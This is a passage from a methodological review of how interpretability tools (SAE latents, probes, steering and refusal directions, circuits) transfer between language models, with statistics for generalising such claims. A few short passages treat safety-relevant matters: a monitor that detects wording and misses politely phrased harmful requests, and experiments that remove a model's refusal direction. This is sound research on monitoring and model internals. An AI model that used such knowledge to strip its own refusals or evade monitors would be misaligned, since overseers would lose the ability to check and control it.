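The causal results are weaker. Faithfulness, a score for whether intervening on a latent changes the behaviour its label describes, averaged about 0.2 for the labels tested across models. But the dedicated SAEs scored only 0.32 to 0.41 in their own models, so much of the shortfall is not due to transfer. In models where a joint label was clear, the shared dictionary scored 0.28, which was not significantly different from any dedicated SAE's score. However, few labels qualified, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

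A latent's faithfulness in one model also only weakly predicts its faithfulness in another. Faithfulness correlated at 0.37 to 0.46 between models, compared with above 0.9 for clarity. Output scores, which measure a latent's influence on what the model writes, correlated at 0.48. Input scores, which measure how well a latent captures patterns in the text, correlated at only 0.52, so the output figure is weak evidence that a latent's influence on output transfers less well than the patterns it captures.

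The researchers then steered each model with its own vectors for 12 of the shared latents. When the steering strength matched the latent's strongest natural values, the share of texts that expressed the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Vectors of the same length for random latents changed that share by at most 4 points. At twice that strength, a latent for geological strata steered all four models. It also promoted related words in different languages, such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3, so counting the words two models share would understate their agreement.

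Latents for month names and for the years in citations detect the same thing in all four models, but steering with them had no useful effect in any model. A latent can detect a word without making the model produce it. This is not a failure of transfer, since there was no steering effect to transfer.

### Agreement built in by training

The researchers note that training optimises two of their measures of sharedness: which latents are selected and what values they take. In their comparison with a shorter training run that omitted cross-model reconstruction (step 4), the correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of shared strongest positions fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. The training objective therefore created part of the agreement. Some of the rest could come from joint selection, which remained in place.

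They answer that nothing in training directly rewards labels that carry over, and that new models can join after the dictionary is frozen. They trained a dictionary on three of the four models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of which model to add, the reconstruction of the added model explained 98% as much variance as that model's dedicated SAE. The added model's latents correlated with those of the first three at 0.79, as strongly as when all four were trained together.

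This answers part of the objection, because a frozen dictionary cannot have adapted to the new model. But the new encoder still trains on latents that the first three models selected, so training still rewards it for selecting the same ones. The decoder vectors offer a check that does not depend on selection. Among latents that all four models use, the distances between vectors in one model correlated at 0.31 with the corresponding distances in another, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. By this measure, the models share some structure, but much less than the correlation of 0.79 suggests.

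### Information that a model may not use

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a sharper split between the information activations contain and its effect on answers. They studied 16 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and used 14 of the models for the main comparisons. They trained a probe on each model to predict, from its activation at the last token of the question, whether it would answer correctly. When they applied the probes to other models, the predictions were right 66% of the time. When they removed the directions the probe used from the models' activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

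The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is thin. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the carried probes gained only about three percentage points, although they beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models. The probes may also detect something simpler than correctness, such as the type of question, which would be enough to beat the baseline if the models do better on some types than others. Testing the probes within one type at a time could rule this out. The paper also does not explain how a probe trained on one model can score the activations of a model with a different width.

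The evidence on use has problems too. The 1.5% figure comes from the five questions that all 14 models answered correctly. That gives at most 70 answers, and 1.5% of 70 is about one. The 5.5% figure is more reliable because it averages eight models with 60 to 100 questions each. But at least ten of the 14 models had answered these questions correctly, and answers to easy questions may be hard to change by any means. They could still be changed, since removing a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model.

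The experiment lacks a control that removes random directions. The correctness directions would have no special role if removing random ones also changed about 5% of answers, but a small one if it changed none.

Before calling a feature unused, researchers should also measure a behaviour that the feature could plausibly affect. The probe reads the activation before the model has started to answer, so it may detect something closer to "this question is difficult". A model would not need that information to choose an answer, but might use it to decide whether to express doubt.

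### Low cosines and working vectors

A direction carried from one model to another can also look wrong and still work. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* tested this with vectors for six emotions in three models that accept both images and text. The researchers built the vectors from activations on stories or images that expressed each emotion. To carry the vectors between models, they fitted rotations on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet, or on 3,000 neutral faces, without using the emotion vectors or their labels.

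They then added the vectors to Qwen3-VL's activations while it looked at a face, and measured the change in the log-probability of the intended emotion. These are the results for vectors built from images:

| Vector | Cosine with native vector | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 1 | 4.96 |
| From Ministral-3, map fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| From Ministral-3, map fitted on photographs | 0.47 | 3.33 |
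| From Ministral-3, no map | about 0 | almost none |

The photograph map preserved less than half of the cosine but 67% of the effect. The difference was even greater for vectors that the researchers built from stories and transferred with the same image-based maps. In pairs involving Ministral-3, these vectors had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 but still raised the intended emotion and lowered the other five.

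A cosine of 0.25 is far from chance, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02. A carried vector with a cosine of 0.25 to the native vector can still have the full effect if later layers respond to only some directions. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, a native vector of (0.50, 0.87, 0) and a carried vector of (0.50, 0, 0.87) have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is 0.25. A carried vector can also have a high cosine and no effect. With a native vector of (0.30, 0.95, 0) and a carried vector of (0, 1, 0), the cosine is 0.95, but the carried vector does nothing because its first coordinate is zero.

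The emotion study found evidence for the first kind of case. The researchers identified a small subspace shared by the three models and split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into the part inside that subspace and the remainder. The shared part steered slightly better than the whole vector, while the remainder did almost nothing. A low cosine with the native vector is therefore a reason to test a carried direction, but it doesn't count as failing any of the three criteria.

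### Matching features in a failed reconstruction

Features can also seem to survive when the SAE as a whole has failed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) applied the SAE from the first-generation Gemma 2B base model to a version fine-tuned on Python code. Other researchers had already found that reuse fails in Gemma 2B. Explained variance fell from 97% to −1,027%, so the squared error was about 11 times the variance. But when they compared the values of 1,000 latents in the two models, about 10% of the latents had correlations above 0.8, and the average correlation was 0.39.

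Both results can be true because the encoder measures an activation along one direction for each latent. If fine-tuning shifts activations along other directions, the reconstruction can collapse while some of these measurements stay the same. The toy model with an extra, unused coordinate showed a similar effect.

Kutsyk and colleagues warn that the 10% could be noise. They compared each latent only with itself, so a search for the best match cannot have produced the high correlations. Latents that rarely fire are a more likely source of error, since some in the sample fired only two or three times in the 256,000 tokens tested.

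They also compared the latents' effects on the output by multiplying each latent's vector by each model's output weights. The average correlation between the two models' results was 0.95, suggesting that the latents still promoted the same words. They later pointed out in a correction that both calculations used the same vector, so the result showed only that fine-tuning had hardly changed the output weights. Researchers have to intervene on a latent to find out whether it still has its old effect.

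### Comparing sets of models

Sun and Toneva argue that researchers can use the similarity of two models' representations to determine whether the models perform a task in the same way, but only by comparing sets of models instead of a single pair. In their terms, an "interpretation" is an account of the steps by which a model does a task, and an "implementation" is any model that fits the account.

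A similarity score for one pair of models is hard to interpret because no set value counts as high. Usama and Chang used a standard score, from 0 to 1, that compares how two models arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.61 on average, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.86. Trained models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.90) than on those that most got right (0.83). A high score therefore does not mean that two models solve a problem in the same way.

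Sun and Toneva get a scale by asking how much implementations of the same interpretation differ from each other. For two models A and B, the algorithm is:

1. Intervene on the components of each model to find those that play no part in the task.
2. Alter these components to make variants. Each variant should still do the task in the same way as the original.
3. Take two variants of A and one of B, and measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's and back.
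4. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the second variant of A as it is to the variant of B, and 0 otherwise.
5. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two scores.

After many rounds, the average total s lies between 0 and 2, and the result is

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of A should be closer to its sibling than to a variant of B about half the time, so s and congruity are both about 1. If they do not, the sibling should nearly always be closer, so s approaches 2 and congruity approaches 0. For example, if siblings are closer in 187 of the 200 comparisons made in 100 rounds, s is 1.87 and congruity is 0.13.

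To calibrate the measure, Sun and Toneva used a task with known solutions: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They made 100 small transformers for each procedure, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so performance could not distinguish them. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and was only 0.01 between the sorting procedures and the other two. The measure can therefore detect partial similarity as well as identity.

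In the indirect-object task about John and Mary, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unimportant attention heads with the same heads' outputs when the names were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity was high within the Pythia and GPT-2 families and low between them, except that Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the name to the output may be similar.

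They also prove two bounds. Let r be the distance between the two models' representations. Let D be the distance between the two interpretations, defined as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Then, under their assumptions,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and Δ is an upper bound on how much the two models' outputs differ. The δ terms measure how far each model's layers are from being linear functions of its output, and how far its output is from being a linear function of its layers. ω is the error in recovering the relevant components from the representations, and L bounds how much a small change in a circuit can change the representation.

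By the second bound, if two representations differ by more than the error terms can explain, their interpretations differ too. The first bound lets us infer similar interpretations from similar representations, but only if κ is small. Suppose that r is 0.1 and that 2ω, the δ terms and Δ add up to 0.2. If each κ is 0.05, D is at most 0.4. If each κ is 2, D could be as high as 4.3, so we can infer almost nothing from the similarity of the representations. κ is this large when an interpretation is so loose that very different models fit it.

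These results are compatible with Braun and colleagues' proof that the same representations can support different functions, because the bounds are informative only when the two models already have similar outputs and their layers are closely related to those outputs. These conditions exclude the most extreme cases.

This is the best available case for treating the criteria as aspects of one thing, but the separate tests are still needed. The algorithm relies on causal evidence from the start, because researchers have to intervene to find out which components they can alter. The choice of alterations also determines the result. With very small alterations, siblings would always be closest and any two models would seem different. Sun and Toneva say that the interventions determine the level of the comparison. The result also applies to a whole task, so two models could find the indirect object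 in the same way even if a particular latent's label failed to carry over.

### Should causal effect decide alone?

One could argue instead that only causal effect should count. If steering along a direction makes the target model refuse requests, it is a refusal direction, regardless of which texts activate it or how poorly the rest of the dictionary reconstructs activations. There are good reasons for this view. Much of the point of interpretability is to predict and control behaviour, and a feature can match perfectly across models without affecting behaviour, as the latents for month names did. Reconstruction error also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to add a single vector to an activation.

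Causal tests become too easy to pass if researchers can choose any correspondence they like. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level of description, any two models with the same outputs on a task share a trivial interpretation, which treats each model as a single step from input to output. They also cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, which implies that the problem remains under mild assumptions if the maps between a network and its interpretation are unrestricted. The correspondence therefore has to be limited by something other than the causal test. One way is to fit the map on ordinary text or images before testing the intervention, as in the emotion study.

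Many uses also involve no intervention. If a monitor meant to detect harmful requests actually detects violent wording, it will miss politely worded harmful requests, even if the same direction steers refusal perfectly. A monitor should therefore be judged by concept identity, whether or not the model itself uses the information. Causal effect is the right criterion for steering and for claims that a feature is part of the model's mechanism. For claims about mechanism, researchers should show that removing the direction weakens the behaviour, not just that adding it has an effect.

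### Reading the pattern of results

A failed test counts against transfer only if the native tool passes it. Suppose the harmful-request latent from the earlier example has an AUC of 0.93 in the medical model, and the carried SAE explains 95% as much variance as the native one, but adding the latent's vector raises refusal by only 12 percentage points, when the claim predicted 30 to 50. If the best native latent raises refusal by 40 points, the carried vector has the wrong direction or length for the medical model. If the best native latent also raises refusal by only 12 points, the medical model probably relies less on this feature at that layer, and the carried vector works as well as the native one. In both cases the latent can still serve as a monitor.

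In the table below, labelling means keeping the latent's old label, monitoring means using its values to detect the concept, and steering means adding its vector to the target's activations. None of these uses requires the whole dictionary to reconstruct activations well. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions also requires a pass on reconstruction fidelity. An untested criterion should count as unknown, and the uses that depend on it should wait until it has been tested.

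| Concept identity | Causal effect | Fidelity | Likely diagnosis | Next test | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The feature has kept its meaning and its effect | Repeat on the kind of text expected in use | Labelling, monitoring, steering |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The target represents the concept but does not use it at this layer, or the push is wrong | Steer with the native direction, at several strengths and layers | Labelling, monitoring |
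| Pass | Pass | Fail | This feature carried over, but much of the dictionary did not | Look for outlier tokens, then train the SAE briefly on the target | Labelling, monitoring and steering with this feature only |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The encoder still detects the concept, but the latent's vector no longer suits the target | Require a minimum number of firings, then build a native direction | Labelling, monitoring with this feature only |
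| Fail | Pass | Pass | The label is wrong in the target, or the vector gives a general push towards the behaviour | Try near misses, and carry an unrelated direction through the same map | Steering, after checking side effects |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The effect may come from disturbing the model | Compare with random directions that have an equal side effect | Steering, only if it clearly beats the controls |
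| Fail | Fail | Pass | The dictionary covers the right space, but its latents divide it differently | Train a probe on all the latents, and look for several counterparts | None for this latent |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The correspondence is wrong, or the target lacks the concept | Train a native probe, then refit the map | None |

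## From the models tested to a wider claim

Each of these diagnoses applies to one target model. Researchers usually want to make claims about models they have not tested, such as every fine-tuned version of Llama, or all chat models. A claim's reference class is the set of models it is about, and the models in a study are a sample from that set. Trott points out that nobody has clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be.

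### Four reference classes

| Reference class | What differs between its members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Random starting weights | Architecture, data and training method |
| Sizes | Width, number of layers and heads | General design, usually the tokeniser and much of the data |
| Fine-tunes | Training after the base model | Architecture and the base model's weights as a starting point |
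| Families | Developer, data, tokeniser and details of the design | Usually the transformer and the task of predicting text |

Success in one class does not establish success in another, because something different varies in each. The classes also have no fixed order of difficulty. A base model's SAE often works unchanged in a fine-tuned version, but McCann's SAEs worked between seeds only after a rotation. A recipe that searches each model afresh needs no rotation, but it could fail on a fine-tuned model that has lost the behaviour.

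A claim that a finding generalises to other seeds covers only seeds trained by the same method. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per architecture. They matched each attention head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more reproducible, while the models' predictions stayed about equally good. Two teams using different optimisers could therefore train similarly capable models and disagree about whether a finding about attention heads survives retraining.

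The class of inputs matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by moving the relevant item to a different position in the prompt. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another. As with Karne's labels, researchers should try reworded prompts in the original model before attributing a failure to the change of model.

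### Heads that move between training runs

Trott tested seeds and sizes together, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The experiment looked for heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it. Trott computed this score on ten English stories, at 16 points in training, and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

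In all four sizes, the highest score began to rise sharply between training steps 512 and 2,000, out of 143,000. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the narrow range of steps at which the rise began.

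The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and agreement between sizes was low. The findings about position also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the token itself, although the findings about timing stayed the same.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for a more complex task. They studied heads that help a model work out the sense of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. In either layer, its attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

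The study also shows why a result for one model size may not hold for another. In the main version of Pythia-14M, disabling the key heads clearly reduced how well the model's representations matched human judgements of word sense. In Pythia-410M, the reduction was about 30 times smaller, and absent in the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads may do the same job in the larger model, which has 16 times as many. Some heads in the larger model also still found the disambiguating word when it was a verb instead of an adjective, which no head in the smaller model did reliably. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the disabling experiment on the other seeds, so the evidence across seeds covers attention and timing, not causal effect.

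Both studies fit earlier work on whole circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) followed circuits through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components carrying it out changed. Claims about when a mechanism forms or which algorithm it follows may therefore generalise further than claims about where it is in the model.

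Trott chose previous-token heads because they are simple and useful for predicting text, so they were likely to appear in every model. That makes them a sensible first test, but success with them is little evidence that findings about features for deception or harm will also generalise.

### Counting models instead of pairs

Eleven models give 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs, but these are not independent observations because each model appears in 20 of them. One unusual model therefore affects 20 results.

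A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let the recovery from source i to target j be

R_ij = μ + s_i + t_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall average, s_i is the effect of the source, t_j the effect of the target and e_ij whatever is peculiar to the pair. If these effects are independent, the average over all ordered pairs of m models has the variance

σ_s²/m + σ_t²/m + σ_e²/(m(m − 1))

Only the last term shrinks with the number of pairs. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 percentage points for sources, 20 for targets and 10 for pairs. With 11 models, the variance is 9.1 + 36.4 + 0.9 = 46.4, which gives a standard error of 6.8 points. Treating the 110 pairs as independent would give √(600/110) = 2.3 points, about a third of the correct figure.

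Political scientists have the same problem with pairs of countries, since a new leader in one country can change its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, derived a standard error that accounts for pairs sharing a member. In their simulations, formulas that ignored this overlap gave standard errors that were far too small. Their own formula became reliable only at about 50 to 100 units, many more than the number of models in most interpretability studies.

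With fewer models, researchers can resample the models themselves:

1. Draw 11 models at random from the 11, allowing repeats.
2. Weight each pair by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was. If the source came up twice and the target three times, the pair counts six times. If either did not come up, the pair drops out.
3. Calculate the weighted average recovery.
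4. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Armstrong and colleagues resampled their 11 models, and the intervals were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs. Average recovery was 16% for the correctness direction on ARC when it was transferred using the map fitted on ordinary questions. Resampling pairs gives an interval from 2% to 30%, which suggests at least some transfer, but resampling models gives −23% to 46%, which is compatible with no transfer.

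Resampling models may still understate the uncertainty of a claim about model families. The 11 models include three each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and models from one developer are likely to resemble each other. The sample size for such a claim is closer to five, the number of families.

### What ten successes out of ten allow

When the map's data included relevant prompts, the carried refusal direction recovered at least 97% of the native effect in each of the 10 targets, averaged over sources. The interval for the overall average was 99% to 106%. It is narrow because the tested targets gave similar results, but it comes from resampling those targets, so it doesn't account for kinds of model that weren't in the sample.

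A different calculation gives a limit on how common failures could be. If a share π of the models in the reference class would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen models all pass is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommend this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For 10 targets it gives 1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.26, so the data do not rule out a failure rate of up to 26% in the class, though the true rate may be much lower.

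| Independent successes, no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 10 targets come from only four families, because Mistral-7B was not among them. If models in the same family tend to pass or fail together, the limit is close to 53%. Counting the 100 source-target pairs as independent successes would give a limit of 3%, which is far too low.

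All of these figures assume a random sample, but the targets were well-known models with public weights. Trott notes that commercial and research interests determine which models exist, so even a study of every available model would not be a random sample of possible ones. No formula corrects for this. Researchers can choose seeds at random, however, so a sample of seeds can meet the assumption. If nine randomly chosen seeds all pass, up to 28% of other seeds could still fail, provided the architecture, data and training method stay the same.

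### How selection inflates a result

Armstrong and colleagues excluded target models whose native tools had too little effect. On ARC this removed the two smallest models, whose accuracy was 34% and 49% with their native directions, compared with 37% and 45% without them. The rule is reasonable because recovery is calculated by dividing by the native effect, but it limits the claim to models in which a native tool works. Transferring a tool is supposed to save the work of building a native one, yet someone with a new model would have to build the native tool to find out whether the claim applies.

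They also added an exclusion rule after seeing results. Removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction made its answers repetitive, so they excluded the model from the test of removing refusal. They reported average recovery with relevant prompts both without this model (82%) and with it (75%).

Choosing the layer or strength on the test data can inflate the measured recovery of a carried direction. Suppose the true recovery is 50% at each of five strengths, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the five measurements will average about 62%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the strength on separate prompts or, as Armstrong and colleagues did, with the native direction, which does not specially favour the carried one.

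If researchers match 20% of a dictionary's latents to latents in another model, and 90% of those pass a test of concept identity, the researchers have shown transfer for 18% of the dictionary. The 90% figure covers only the matched latents, so reporting it alone leaves out the other 80% of the dictionary.

**Using a threshold without a null expectation.** A null expectation is the score that unrelated objects would get. A cosine of 0.7 would be extremely rare between two random directions, but attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads have a positive cosine. As an invented example, suppose that unrelated heads average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best match among 8 independent candidates would average about 0.61, and the best among 64 about 0.75, so with 64 candidates a typical unrelated head would pass a threshold of 0.7. Bali and colleagues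 did find slightly higher similarity when they searched all layers instead of one, and attributed the rise to the larger pool of candidates.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) searched for circuits in 12 combinations of model and task, covering several families. By one measure, which restores activations inside the circuit, every circuit scored at least 0.91. By another, which removes everything outside the circuit, scores on the same task ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. A paper could therefore report success in every family or a failure on Gemma, depending on the measure used. This illustrates a warning from Joshi and colleagues that different papers can use the word "circuit" to refer to different quantities and interventions.

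### A published reporting rule

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework that sorts the evidence for a circuit into five types instead of giving it one score. Under its *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization*, researchers should find the mechanism in at least one other model family, and must report the family, the criterion for a match, the result and the null expectation. Different sizes of GPT-2 do not count as different families. The project's formal specification, *External Validity*, adds that researchers should state the criterion before looking for a match.

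These reporting requirements are good and would expose several of the problems described above. The pass condition is much weaker, because success in one family is consistent with a failure rate of 95%, and a team that tried five families could pass by reporting only the one that worked.

The suggested thresholds also need more support. For cosine similarity, the criterion's page gives 0.7 and the specification gives 0.6, and both assume that a map has been fitted between the two models. The specification also suggests a Jaccard index of at least 0.4 between sets of components. However, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, pairs of circuits that failed on each other's inputs still had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions. That study compared connections within a model rather than components across model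 families, but it gives little reason to trust 0.4 as a sign of shared function.

The project has not yet met its own standard. It has begun structural comparisons with Gemma 2B and Qwen 0.5B but has not completed the causal tests. According to *The Five Validity Types*, no published interpretability paper has satisfied all five parts of the framework. The criterion would be better if it kept the reporting list but replaced the single required model family with a count of all the families tried, including failures.

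### A one-page report form

The form below combines the blanks in a transfer claim with the details needed to judge how widely the claim applies. The right-hand column contains the entries for Trott's Pythia experiment.

| Item | What to report | Trott's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The recipe, tool or conclusion that should carry over | A recipe for finding heads that attend to the previous token, and conclusions about their timing and position |
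| Models | Every source and target, with size, seed and training stage | Nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 points in training |
| Reference class | The untested models that the claim covers | Other seeds of these four models, trained on the same data |
| Correspondence | How the counterpart was chosen, and from how many candidates | The highest-scoring head among all heads in each model |
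| Inputs | The texts used, and any used to fit or choose something | Ten English stories of about 1,000 words each |
| Concept identity | Result, tolerance and native comparison | Attention patterns only; no tolerance fixed in advance |
| Causal effect | Result, prediction and controls | Not tested |
| Reconstruction fidelity | Result and native comparison | Does not apply, since heads do not reconstruct activations |
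| Null expectation | The score for unrelated objects, after the same search | None stated; scores early in training give a rough baseline |
| Independent units | Number of models, sizes and families, not pairs | 36 training runs, four sizes, one family |
| Selection | Exclusions, and choices made after seeing results | Previous-token heads chosen as a likely success; position results changed with the measure |
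| Result | Successes, failures and uncertainty | Sharp rise between steps 512 and 2,000; layer varied between seeds and sizes |

The same results could lead to three very different sentences in a paper's abstract:

1. **Cautious:** "In nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, the strongest attention to the previous token on English stories began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, while the layer of the strongest head varied."
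2. **Broader:** "Pythia models develop previous-token heads at about the same point in training, whatever their size."
3. **Overreaching:** "Language models learn to use the previous token after about two billion tokens of training, through a universal mechanism."

The cautious sentence reports only what Trott measured. The broader one is a plausible hypothesis, but it extends the result to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, 29 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. To support it, researchers would need to repeat the measurement in the larger models.

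The overreaching sentence extends the finding to a wider set of models and to a property the experiment did not test. All 36 models belong to one family and learned from the same data, so the experiment cannot show whether two billion tokens is typical of language models in general. It also did not disable any heads, so it provides no evidence about how the models use them. Trott makes neither claim and describes the experiment as a test of the simplest case.
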